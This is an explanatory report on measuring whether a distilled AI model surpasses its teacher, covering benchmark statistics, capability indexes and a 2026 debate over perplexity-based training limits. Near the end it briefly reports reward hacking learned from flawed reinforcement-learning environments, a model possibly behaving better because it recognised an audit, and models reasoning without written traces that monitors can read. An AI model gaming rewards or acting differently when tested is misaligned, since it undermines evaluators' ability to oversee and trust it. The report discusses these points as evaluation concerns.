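Published tests are often much shorter than that. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, has 322 questions in its main test. Its top five systems disagree on only 3.6% of them, which makes small leads easier to detect. But with a stricter 1% risk of a false alarm, the smallest detectable lead is still 3.6 points, and the largest gap among the five is 2.8. A single language has about 26 questions, so two systems that disagree on a quarter of the answers would have to be 34 points apart for the test to detect a difference. *PolyRoute* therefore does not rank systems by language.

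Related questions add to the uncertainty. If the 200 biology questions came from 40 laboratory procedures, with five questions on each, a model that misunderstood one procedure might miss all five. The test would then provide less information than 200 unrelated questions, so testers should calculate the error by procedure rather than by question.

Who bears the burden of proof matters as much as the arithmetic. With these 200 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the student's biology lead runs from about −3 to +11 points. That range is too wide for a regulator to prove that the student is ahead, or for the developer to prove that any lead is below 2 points. If the burden is on the regulator, developers benefit from short tests, which rarely prove a lead. Putting the burden on the developer seems better for a safety rule, because a developer who wants a clear answer then has a reason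 to pay for enough questions.

### Many tests give many chances to win

Under the "any task" reading, every test gives the student another chance to win. Suppose a student exactly equals its teacher in all six abilities. If any higher score counts as a win, the student will win at least one test with probability 1 − (1/2)^6, or about 98%, so a rule written that way would ban nearly every student that only matches its teacher.

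Requiring each lead to pass the 5% test helps, but across six tests the chance of at least one false difference is still 1 − 0.95^6, or about 26%. The chance of at least one false win for the student is about 14%. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the same 26% as an upper figure for the six possible pairs of four models, and reports about 19% in a simulation, where the pairs overlapped.

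The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% by the number of tests. Each of the six leads must then pass at 0.83%, which requires a z of about 2.64. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It applies that threshold to the strongest result, 1% (one-fifth of 5%) to the next, and so on until a result fails. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares eleven strategies and recommends the Šidák correction for confidence intervals on samples below 100. With six tests, that correction is almost the same as Bonferroni's.

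These corrections can change published rankings. When *evalci* (2026) re-analysed a public comparison of several models, about a third of the gaps between adjacent models on the leaderboard were no longer statistically significant.

Suppose each of the invented student's six tests had 200 questions, and the two models disagreed on 48 of them. The 12-point lead in mathematics gives a z of 3.46 and remains significant after the correction, as do the deficits of 12 points on long tasks and 18 on factual knowledge. The 4-point differences in coding, biology and cyber tasks are too small to show which model is better. The student has surpassed its teacher on the "any task" reading, but only because of mathematics, and the two clear deficits rule out dominance.

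Correcting for six tests raises the number of questions needed to confirm a 4-point lead from about 1,170 to about 1,800. It also makes testers more likely to miss a real lead. If the rule names one ability in advance, such as biology, the student has only one chance to win, so the testers need no correction.

### Uneven students in practice

Microsoft's phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from December 2024, is an early example of a student whose developers said it had surpassed its teacher, OpenAI's GPT-4o. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) trained it largely on synthetic text and wrote in *Phi-4 Technical Report* that it "substantially surpasses its teacher model" at answering science and mathematics questions. Of the 13 tests on which they compared the two models, phi-4 led only on graduate-level science questions (56.1 to 50.6) and competition mathematics (80.4 to 74.6). It trailed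 on the other 11, narrowly on some but by a wide margin on following instructions (63.0 to 84.8) and short factual questions (3.0 to 39.4). To check that phi-4 had not simply memorised old mathematics problems, Microsoft also tested it on contests held after the training data was collected, and it did well. The claim is therefore fair for science and mathematics, but it would be badly wrong if applied to all the tasks tested.

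Results can be uneven even within one subject. In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) distilled a 30-billion-parameter teacher into an 8-billion-parameter student and tested both on six sets of mathematics problems. The student led on four and had the higher average, 76.1 to 73.8. It trailed 67.5 to 72.3 on the 2026 AIME, an American competition, but led on the 2024 and 2025 editions. Its 2024 lead, 80.4 to 77.1, amounts to about one problem, because the test has only 30. Fang and colleagues averaged 16 answers to each problem, which reduces the effect of luck in any one answer but doesn't make up for having so few problems.

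The training method probably explains how this student got ahead. Ordinary on-policy distillation changes the student most where it differs most from the teacher, and much of that difference was in wording and formatting. Fang and colleagues instead used the teacher only to choose which habits from the student's own earlier training to strengthen. With the ordinary method, the same student averaged 65.7, well below its teacher.

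Training can also make a student worse. In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) fine-tuned students on the step-by-step solutions of larger models. They repeated an earlier experiment on five mathematics benchmarks, this time including the students' scores from before training, and found that most students scored lower after training.

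The researchers then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers had led the untrained students by more than 30 points on average, and kept every correct solution from the teachers. The smallest student, with half a billion parameters, learned from a 14-billion-parameter teacher. On a task about following five objects through a series of swaps, it rose from 15.6% to 99%, above its teacher's 90%. On a task about putting seven objects in order from a set of clues, it fell from 22% to 19%, while its teacher scored 77.2%. A 7-billion-parameter student with the same teacher scored higher than the teacher on six of the 15 tasks and lower on nine.

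These comparisons are rough because Kajitsuka and colleagues scored the trained students on about 100 questions per task and the teachers on about 250, so the published totals can't be used to match their answers question by question. The 7-billion-parameter student's leads of 8 to 10.4 points on the three object-tracking tasks look large enough to be real, but its 4.4-point lead on completing sequences of brackets does not.

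The worst result came from a counting task outside the 15. A 7-billion-parameter student that scored 82% before training fell to between 40% and 56%, depending on the teacher, although all four teachers scored about 90% or more. Kajitsuka and colleagues leave the cause open, but found in a separate mathematics experiment that students with fewer parameter updates declined less. The developer hasn't lost the ability, because it can still send counting questions to the student's earlier version.

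A student can also appear to beat its teacher without having learned the task. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities*, Chaganti (2026) used an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model to teach a 0.6-billion-parameter student to summarise news articles and give each one five labels. The student learned from 401 articles, and three AI judges from other model families marked the results on 93 new ones. The student's scores are averages over three training runs.

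| Output | Before training | Student | Teacher | Gap closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary quality | 56.3 | 75.1 | 88.6 | 58% |
| Urgency label | 55.8 | 72.4 | 67.7 | 139% |
| Framing label | 51.2 | 58.4 | 63.4 | 59% |
| Sentiment label | 48.8 | 69.2 | 81.7 | 62% |
| Depth label | 51.2 | 42.7 | 48.4 | 304% |
| Tone label | 32.6 | 34.1 | 77.4 | 3% |

The student beats the teacher only on urgency, and that win is almost no evidence that it judges urgency better. About 74% of the test articles were "evergreen", so a program that gave every article that label would have beaten both models. The student chose "evergreen" most of the time. Testers can catch this problem by adding a column for the best score possible from giving every article the same label.

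On depth, the student got worse, but its gap closure is 304%. The student scored below the untrained model, which had itself scored slightly above the teacher. The numerator and denominator are therefore both negative, which makes the ratio positive. Chaganti warns that gap closure can be unstable in this way and reports plain differences alongside the ratios.

The averages also hide large differences between training runs. The three runs differed only in their random seed, but accuracy on tone ranged from 11.8% to 58.1%. This variation doesn't affect a verdict on one saved model, but it matters if a regulator wants to approve a training recipe, because one run that stays below the teacher is weak evidence that the next will too.

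The student's results also varied by article length within the summary test. On the 71 longer articles, its summaries were faithful to the source 79% of the time, up from 72% before training. On the 22 short ones, faithfulness fell from 64% to 55% because the student padded its summaries with invented details. Chaganti treats this drop as a sign of direction rather than a firm result because there were so few short articles.

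### Losses outside the headline score

Most of these tests measure whether an answer is right. Wang (2026) argues in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* that a student can match its teacher in correctness while losing the qualities that made the teacher dependable. These include calibration (whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness to unusual or hostile inputs, and sensible choices about which requests to refuse.

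Wang calls the mistake the retention assumption. If m is the main score and c is some other ability that matters in use, people slide from "m(student) ≈ m(teacher)" to "c(student) ≈ c(teacher)", which doesn't follow. To measure what the main score leaves out, Wang defines an off-metric loss:

Δ = average over x in D of d( φ(T, x), φ(S, x) ).

T and S are the teacher and student, and D is a set of inputs that puts the ability under stress. φ is something observable about a model's behaviour on input x, and d measures how far apart the two models' observations are. Suppose both models get 60 out of 100 ambiguous questions right, but the teacher reports 60% confidence on each question and the student reports 95%. If φ is confidence and d is the plain difference, Δ is 35 points, although the models are equally accurate.

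Wang supports the argument with existing studies instead of new experiments. One study of distilled models of computer code found that the students' performance dropped by up to 285% more than their teachers' under adversarial attack. In up to 62% of cases, the tests also revealed differences in behaviour that accuracy scores had missed. Both figures are maximums, so typical figures may be much smaller.

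The proposed remedy is a Distillation Loss Statement, a short declaration published with each student model. A made-up entry for the invented student might look like this.

| Item | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Mathematics help for university students |
| Main score | Mathematics, 82 against the teacher's 70 |
| Other abilities that matter | Recognising doubtful answers; refusing dangerous laboratory requests |
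| What the developer tried to preserve | The teacher's stated confidence and its refusals |
| Stress tests | Ambiguous problems; requests near the line between safe and dangerous |
| Losses found or not measured | Overconfident by 35 points on ambiguous problems; resistance to hostile prompts not measured |
| Losses accepted or changes intended | Weaker factual recall; fewer refusals of harmless chemistry questions |
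| Consequence for users | Unsuitable where nobody checks the answers |

Wang answers five objections. If distillation is meant to lose something, Wang argues, developers should name the losses that matter. Wang concedes that a narrow, low-risk student may need a statement of only a few lines. Measuring everything would be expensive and inconsistent, so the statement standardises the questions and sets no universal thresholds. Outsiders can't inspect a closed teacher's probabilities, but they can observe its refusals, its use of tools and how much its answers vary. Some departures from the teacher are improvements, so the statement has a place for intended changes.

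These replies are convincing for buyers who want to know whether a student can replace its teacher. The formula is less helpful for a rule about surpassing, because Δ measures how much the two models differ, not which is better. A student that refuses more often than its teacher could have the same Δ as one that refuses less often. Adding reliability tests to the profile would also give developers a new way around a dominance rule, because a stronger student could stay legal just by being poorly calibrated. A regulator should report such losses separately and not let them offset gains in ability.

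Refusals can distort the ability scores. The hypothetical student's biology lead is 8 questions out of 200. If the teacher refused 8 questions it could have answered and the student refused none, those refusals would account for the entire lead. Testers should count refusals separately from wrong answers, then repeat the test with versions of both models that don't refuse.

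## Combining the tasks into one score

In the invented example, the student scores higher than the teacher on three tests and lower on three. A regulator who wants a single verdict has to combine the six results, and the simplest way is to average them. The teacher averages 55 and the student 52.7, so by this measure the student has not surpassed its teacher, though some other weightings of the tests would put it ahead.

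| Weighting | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| All six tests equal | 55.0 | 52.7 |
| Mathematics and coding count double | 57.5 | 57.75 |
| Biology and cyber count double | 50.0 | 48.25 |
| Factual knowledge left out | 50.0 | 50.8 |
| Only mathematics, coding and long tasks | 60.0 | 61.3 |

If wᵢ is the weight on test i, the student leads overall when

Σ wᵢ · (sᵢ − tᵢ) > 0.

For the invented student to win, 12 times the weight on mathematics plus 4 times the weights on coding and biology must exceed 18 times the weight on factual knowledge plus 12 times the weight on long tasks and 4 times the weight on cyber. With equal weights, the student's side is 20 and the teacher's is 34, so the teacher wins. Doubling the weights on mathematics and coding raises the student's side to 36, so the student wins.

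When each model wins at least one test, whoever sets the weights can make either one score higher overall. The student leads under every set of positive weights only if it dominates the teacher, meaning it does at least as well on every test and better on at least one.

The purpose of the rule can help the regulator choose the weights. A regulator worried about AI systems automating AI research could defend the weights in the last row of the table, since that research consists largely of mathematics, coding and long projects. If it is worried about the spread of useful abilities, weights based on what people use models for make more sense. Equal weights are no more neutral, because they depend on how someone happened to divide the subjects into tests. The regulator should publish the weights before anyone tests the student.

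### The capability index

The best-known capability index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates from many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it. They give each model m an ability C, and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

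score(m, b) = σ( α_b · (C_m − D_b) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope controls how fast the score changes around that point. Two benchmarks of equal difficulty (145.4) in Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrate this.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
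|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. The models don't all need to have taken the same tests. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch sets it by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

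Each model has only one ability number, and a higher ability raises the expected score on every benchmark. The formula therefore predicts that the model with the higher ability will score higher on every benchmark. It cannot represent a student that is better at mathematics and worse at facts, so the unevenness is counted as error.

Suppose the six tests in the invented profile all have a slope of 0.1. Turning the formula round converts each pair of scores into a difference in ability:

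difference = [ ln( s / (1 − s) ) − ln( t / (1 − t) ) ] / α.

The student is 6.7 index points ahead of the teacher on mathematics, 1.7 on coding and 1.6 on biology. It is 9.0 behind on factual knowledge, 4.9 on long tasks and 2.0 on cyber. On average, it is about 1 point behind. The formula uses that average to predict that the student trails by about 2 percentage points on every test. The student actually leads by 12 percentage points on mathematics and trails by 18 on factual knowledge.

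An index also weights the tasks. Benchmarks with steeper slopes separate models more sharply, so they have more influence on the fit. If mathematics and coding had slopes of 0.2 and the other tests stayed at 0.1, a simple least-squares fit would put the student 0.2 points ahead instead of 1 point behind. The slopes are estimated from the scores of all the models in the database, so no regulator chooses them, but they don't reflect the purpose of the rule. Ho and colleagues also point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight, even though the questions are the same.

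A plain total is the right summary under the Rasch model, which the textbook *AI Measurement Science* describes. This model applies the same curve to single questions and gives them all the same slope. As a result, two people who answer the same questions and get the same number right have the same estimated ability, regardless of which ones they got right. A regulator who uses an unweighted total is in effect assuming that every question separates strong models from weak ones equally well.

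### The Bayesian version

In November 2026 Epoch replaced its method of fitting the index with a Bayesian one. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) says the new method gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and lets models be compared directly. The S-shaped formula is the same, but the computer now produces thousands of plausible sets of abilities, difficulties and slopes, called draws, instead of one best set. Sets that fit the scores better appear more often. Epoch reports a model's average ability across the draws, with a 90% credible interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

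To compare a student with its teacher, testers can subtract the teacher's ability from the student's in each draw. Epoch AI normally takes 4,000 draws. If the difference is positive in 3,400 of them, the probability that the student has the higher index is 85%.

This is more accurate than checking whether two published intervals overlap. Suppose the student scores 161 and the teacher 159, each plus or minus 2.5 points. If their errors were independent, the probability that the student is ahead would be about 82%. But they share some of the error, because overestimating the difficulty of a test that both models took raises both ability estimates. If the correlation between the errors were 0.6, the probability would be about 93%.

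Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no intervals because the scale is defined by fixing their scores, not because their abilities are known perfectly.

The probability also depends on the formula, which assumes that each model has one general ability. The probability that one model's ability is higher than the other's is only useful if that assumption is roughly true.

### Is there one general ability?

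There is good evidence that a single number can capture much of how a model performs across benchmarks. Epoch AI measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank models, on a scale where 1 is identical and 0 is unrelated, and found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Ho and colleagues' formula accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25.

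Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of much the same data. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of what remains. The first sum, or component, weighted all the main benchmarks positively and fairly evenly, and captured about half the variance.

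The second component was only borderline distinguishable from noise. Doing well at computer-use and other multi-step tasks raised a model's score on it, while doing well at vision and the hardest mathematics lowered it. The component was named "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's.

Other researchers have disagreed about the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two studies from 2023. Burnell and colleagues found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilic found only one.

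These findings come from models of very different strength, which makes the general factor look more dominant than it would be between a student and a teacher at about the same level, where a rule about surpassing is hardest to apply. Epoch warns of this in its correlation study. A 2019 model and a 2025 model will rank the same way on almost any test. Suppose general ability varies across models with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each test adds an independent specialisation with a standard deviation of 4. Two tests then have a correlation of 100 / (100 + 16), or 0.86. Among models whose general ability has a standard deviation of only 3 points, the correlation falls to 9 / (9 + 16), or 0.36.

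In September 2026, Epoch AI's general index put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On a separate index for software engineering, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164. Epoch had found in May that most generations of Claude models did better at software engineering than their general index implied. When a general index errs in the same direction for years, a regulator should treat the error as a real difference in ability rather than noise.

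Distilled students may fit the general factor even less well. Most models in Epoch's data come from developers that try to improve everything at once, whereas a developer may distil a student on one subject. Epoch AI says that highly specialised models may get a low index despite being very capable in their field. Microsoft's phi-4, which beat its teacher at competition mathematics but fell far behind it on short factual questions, would be hard to place on any single scale.

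*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In the "deep" explanation, a single underlying ability drives performance on apparently unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers invest in improving all of them. Benchmark scores would look about the same either way, though Epoch takes the second component as weak evidence for the contingent explanation. If the contingent explanation is right, a student's index partly reflects how widely its developer chose to train it.

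A regulator can check how well an index describes a particular student by estimating the index from most of the student's tests and using it to predict the scores on the others. If the predictions miss by 15 points, the index is a poor summary of that student, even if its credible interval is narrow. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) argue for judging benchmarking methods in a similar way, by how efficiently they predict performance on unseen tasks, and studied this using results from 65 models on 109,564 test items.

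An index with several abilities per model would fit uneven students better. But the student could then lead on one ability and trail on another, so the regulator would have to choose weights again.

### Letting the tests vote

Another approach is to treat each test as one vote, ignoring the size of the lead. This avoids having to decide how many points of mathematics are worth a point of translation. With two models, the one that wins more tests wins overall. The invented student and teacher would tie, with three wins each.

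Voting becomes less reliable with three or more models, as when a student goes on to teach another. Suppose three tests give these rankings.

| Test | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | First student | Teacher | Second student |
| Factual knowledge | Teacher | Second student | First student |
| Long tasks | Second student | First student | Teacher |

The first student beats the teacher on two of three tests, and the second student, which the first one taught, beats the first on two of three. Each student has therefore surpassed its own teacher, but the original teacher also beats the second student on two of the three tests.

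The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule avoids every problem of this kind. Treat the tests as voters and the models as candidates. With three or more models, no rule based only on the tests' rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a consistent overall ranking for any set of votes.
- If every test ranks one model above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tests rank those two.
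- No single test always decides the result.

Ranking models by their average position breaks the third condition. Suppose a student beats its teacher on two tests and loses on one. Two other models then join the ranking, and both score below the student and teacher on the first two tests but between them on the third. If first place earns 3 points, second 2, third 1 and fourth 0, the student gets 3 + 3 + 0 = 6 and the teacher gets 2 + 2 + 3 = 7. The teacher now ranks above the student only because the other two models were included.

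The theorem does not apply to averages and indexes, because they use the size of each lead, but they are also sensitive to changes that should not matter. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) studied seven benchmarks that combine scores and eleven that combine rankings. The more the rankings of models differed between a benchmark's tasks, the more easily its overall ranking changed after an irrelevant change, such as adding a model or altering a task without changing how the models ranked on it.

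The invented student shows how this can happen with an average. Suppose half the questions in both the factual knowledge and long-task tests are faulty, and neither model can score on them. On factual knowledge, the teacher's score falls from 80 to 40 and the student's from 62 to 31. On long tasks, the teacher's falls from 50 to 25 and the student's from 38 to 19. The teacher still scores higher on both tests, but the student now has the higher average across all the tests, 44.3 to 44.2.

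So a regulator can't expect a varied set of tests to give a stable ranking of uneven models. Dropping tests until the rest agree would make the ranking more stable, but could hide the subject in which the student had surpassed the teacher. It seems better to keep the variety and accept that some close comparisons have no robust answer.

### Saturated and contaminated tests

A saturated test, on which strong models score close to 100%, adds little to an average but can seriously distort an index. In the S-shaped formula, a score of exactly 100% corresponds to infinite ability, so Epoch caps scores at 99.9%. A perfect score on ARC-AGI, taken alone, would then imply an ability of about 178, compared with about 167 if the cap were 99%.

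A model's other scores reduce the effect of the choice of clipping point on its estimate, but the choice still affects the published index, according to the title of a post by Tim H (2026), *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. Epoch limits the problem by including a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. Testers comparing two models should apply that rule to both, then repeat the calculation with a different clipping point and without the saturated tests.

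Errors in the answer key cause a related problem. If 5% of a test's answers are wrong, a perfect model scores about 95%, and the formula counts the missing 5% as a lack of ability.

Contamination means that a model has seen the test questions, or close copies of them, in training. A student can see them indirectly, because a teacher that memorised a test may reproduce its questions and answers in the text it writes for the student. The student in the invented example trails the teacher by 14 points in total across the six tests, so a 15-point gain from contamination on any one test would put its average ahead.

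Developers also train for particular benchmarks on purpose. Epoch says this can make its index overestimate some models, and sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do it more aggressively. Developers can also choose which results to publish, so Epoch uses its own tests and independent leaderboards, which report unfavorable results too.

A legal limit on the combined score would give developers a reason to lower it. As with a dominance rule, a developer could keep a strong coding model legal by letting it forget obscure facts. A separate limit for each important subject would prevent this, but secret test questions would not, because the model really has become worse at facts.

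Epoch AI publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cyber tasks, on the same scale as its general index. The regulator could require a student to stay within the margin on each index that matters for the rule. A subject index based on a few benchmarks will be less certain, so this approach means paying for more tests.

### Setting a margin and a required probability

A rule based on an index needs a margin, m, and a required probability. Testers calculate the share of draws in which C_student − C_teacher > m. The table assumes a margin of 2 points and a standard error of 1.5 for the difference.

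| Estimated lead of the student | Probability that it is ahead at all | Probability that it is ahead by more than 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 25% | 2% |
| 0 | 50% | 9% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 91% | 50% |
| 3 | 98% | 75% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 98% |

One way to choose the margin is by how much progress it represents. Epoch AI found that the best models had gained about 14 index points a year since September 2024, so a margin of 2 points is about seven weeks of progress. The margin can also be compared with the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points roughly matched a doubling of that length, so 2 points would mean tasks about 32% longer, though the relationship may have changed since.

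The margin should also be large enough to measure. Epoch's 90% intervals, published before the Bayesian change, were 140.9 to 143.7 for OpenAI's o1 and 142.6 to 147.3 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. With so much uncertainty, a margin of half a point would be meaningless. But a margin of 10 points would allow more than eight months of progress in one generation. If large differences matter and the tests can't detect small ones, the regulator should require more tests and keep the margin small.

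The required probability depends on which mistake is worse. Let B be the cost of blocking a student that is within the margin, and A the cost of allowing one that exceeds it. Blocking is the better choice when the probability of exceeding the margin is above

B / (A + B).

If wrongly allowing a student is nine times as bad as wrongly blocking one, the threshold is 10%. With the numbers in the table, the regulator would block any student with an estimated lead of more than about 0.1 points, because allowing for uncertainty takes up nearly the whole margin. A developer could pay for more tests to reduce the uncertainty, which would allow a larger estimated lead. If the regulator instead had to be 95% sure before blocking, a student could have an estimated lead of almost 4.5 points and still be allowed.

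The regulator should also fix the version of the index. Epoch refits it as new results arrive, so a model's value may shift slightly even when its scores have not changed. A student within the margin in March could exceed it in June because the index was refitted after someone else released a model. Storing the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes with the frozen baseline would prevent this, provided that both models take the same tests.

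These probabilities don't account for the choice of tests, so testers should recalculate the result leaving out one test at a time. For the invented student, leaving out only the factual knowledge test changes the result by putting it ahead of the teacher. The regulator should treat a result that changes this way as unresolved and require more evidence from whoever has the burden of proof.

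## Using text prediction as the yardstick

The verdict from a capability index can change when someone drops a test or refits the scale. Some researchers would rather use a simpler measure, how well a model predicts text it wasn't trained on. Developers already track this measure while they build a model, and in late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic argued in public about whether to base limits on it.

### From word probabilities to a score

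Developers first train a language model to predict the next token across a very large body of text, and later train it to answer questions or use tools. The first stage, called pretraining, produces the base model. Pretraining loss measures how badly the base model predicts text that was not in its training data.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model "I really like" and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester repeats this for each token, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results:

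loss = −(1/N) · Σ ln(probability of the token that came next).

Here is the calculation for two models, with invented probabilities.

| Next token | Teacher's probability | −ln | Student's probability | −ln |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "really", after "I" | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.04 | 3.22 |
| "like", after "I really" | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| "chocolate", after "I really like" | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.02 | 3.91 |
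| Average (loss) | | 2.07 | | 2.61 |

A lower loss is better, so the teacher predicts this sentence better overall, although the student did better on "like". Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is 7.9 for the teacher and 13.6 for the student. A perplexity of 7.9 means the teacher is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity because it is the logarithm of the perplexity.

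### Pachocki's proposal

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should use this number to compare their models and set shared safety standards. He reasons that pretraining builds a compressor, because software that predicts text better can store it in less space, and that most other methods only make use of the resulting intelligence. On this view, better compression is the main source of surprising new abilities.

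OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its models alongside the argument. The values below for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 come from Faisal's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (2026), and those for the two newest models come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the debate. The last column converts each value into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token.

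| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

Even these small differences may matter, because Pachocki links values below 0.8 to the arrival of transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity, and expects more of them at 0.68 to 0.70. Under the proposal quoted in Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, developers would agree on a limit "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross it until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to today's monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Later limits would work the same way.

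机器之心 lists the practical advantages of measuring text prediction. A single number covers a broad range of abilities, and it doesn't saturate as quickly as benchmarks. It can be a warning sign of abilities nobody has thought to test. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, when the model may be less dangerous.

Pachocki also names four weaknesses of this measure, listed in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). Laboratories' numbers are hard to compare, a given loss doesn't correspond to any particular dangerous ability, and the measure ignores advances outside pretraining. Finally, some text is unpredictable for any model, so nobody knows how much further loss can fall.

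### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

Most importantly, loss does not measure anything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan's article, as reported by 机器之心, compares loss with Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The last column adds the figures Epoch AI published in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

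| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch's public index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 to 130 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 0.279 | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024), or 3.6 | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 |

The Claude losses are on a different scale from OpenAI's, so they can only be compared with each other. A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 is the stronger model. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives the same figures for both models and draws the same conclusion.

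Epoch's uncertainty intervals also support it, because the interval for GPT-4.5 (131.4 to 139.3) doesn't overlap with the one for o3 (143.9 to 148.9). The small step between the first two Sonnets could be noise, but the step to Claude 3.7 Sonnet is larger than the uncertainty. Epoch's index and Anthropic's are not fully independent, because one is modelled on the other.

Some of the progress that text prediction misses comes from letting models reason at length before they answer. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that such reasoning does not reduce perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the blogger thezvi points out that the prediction loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Epoch AI's index rose from 126 to 152 over the same period.

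Loss is a better yardstick for models released a few months apart in the same family. According to figures 机器之心 takes from Anthropic's charts, Claude Fable 5 has a loss of 0.250 and an index of 169.9, Fable 5.1 has 0.248 and 174.6, Fable 5.2 has 0.237 and 179.4, and an unreleased model from November has 0.225 and 186.3. The index rises each time loss falls, but not in proportion. From Fable 5 to 5.1, the index rose 4.7 points as loss fell by 0.002, while from Fable 5.2 to the November model, it rose 6.9 points as loss fell by 0.012.

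Kaplan's second drawback is that developers could easily make loss look worse than it should. They could change how the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) declines at the end of training, add a second training objective, or let the format of the test text drift from that of the training text. These changes wouldn't necessarily weaken the model after reinforcement learning, and they would cost the developer almost nothing, since customers don't pay for low loss. To lower a capability index, a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results, and auditors would have a better chance of catching the lie.

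The third is that a limit on pretraining would push laboratories towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a flaw in one environment's rewards can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave. Kaplan also cites automated audits of four models that went through later training together. Their scores, where lower means less misaligned behaviour, fall from 3.19 for the smallest, Claude Haiku 5.5, through 3.10 and 2.79 to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2.

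This is weak evidence, as Kaplan admits. There are only four models, and Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better because it recognized the test. Kaplan also concedes that models with lower loss can do more without writing their reasoning down, which makes them harder to monitor, but replies that the monitoring models will improve too. That seems less certain than Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning, because better monitors are of little use if there is no written reasoning to read.

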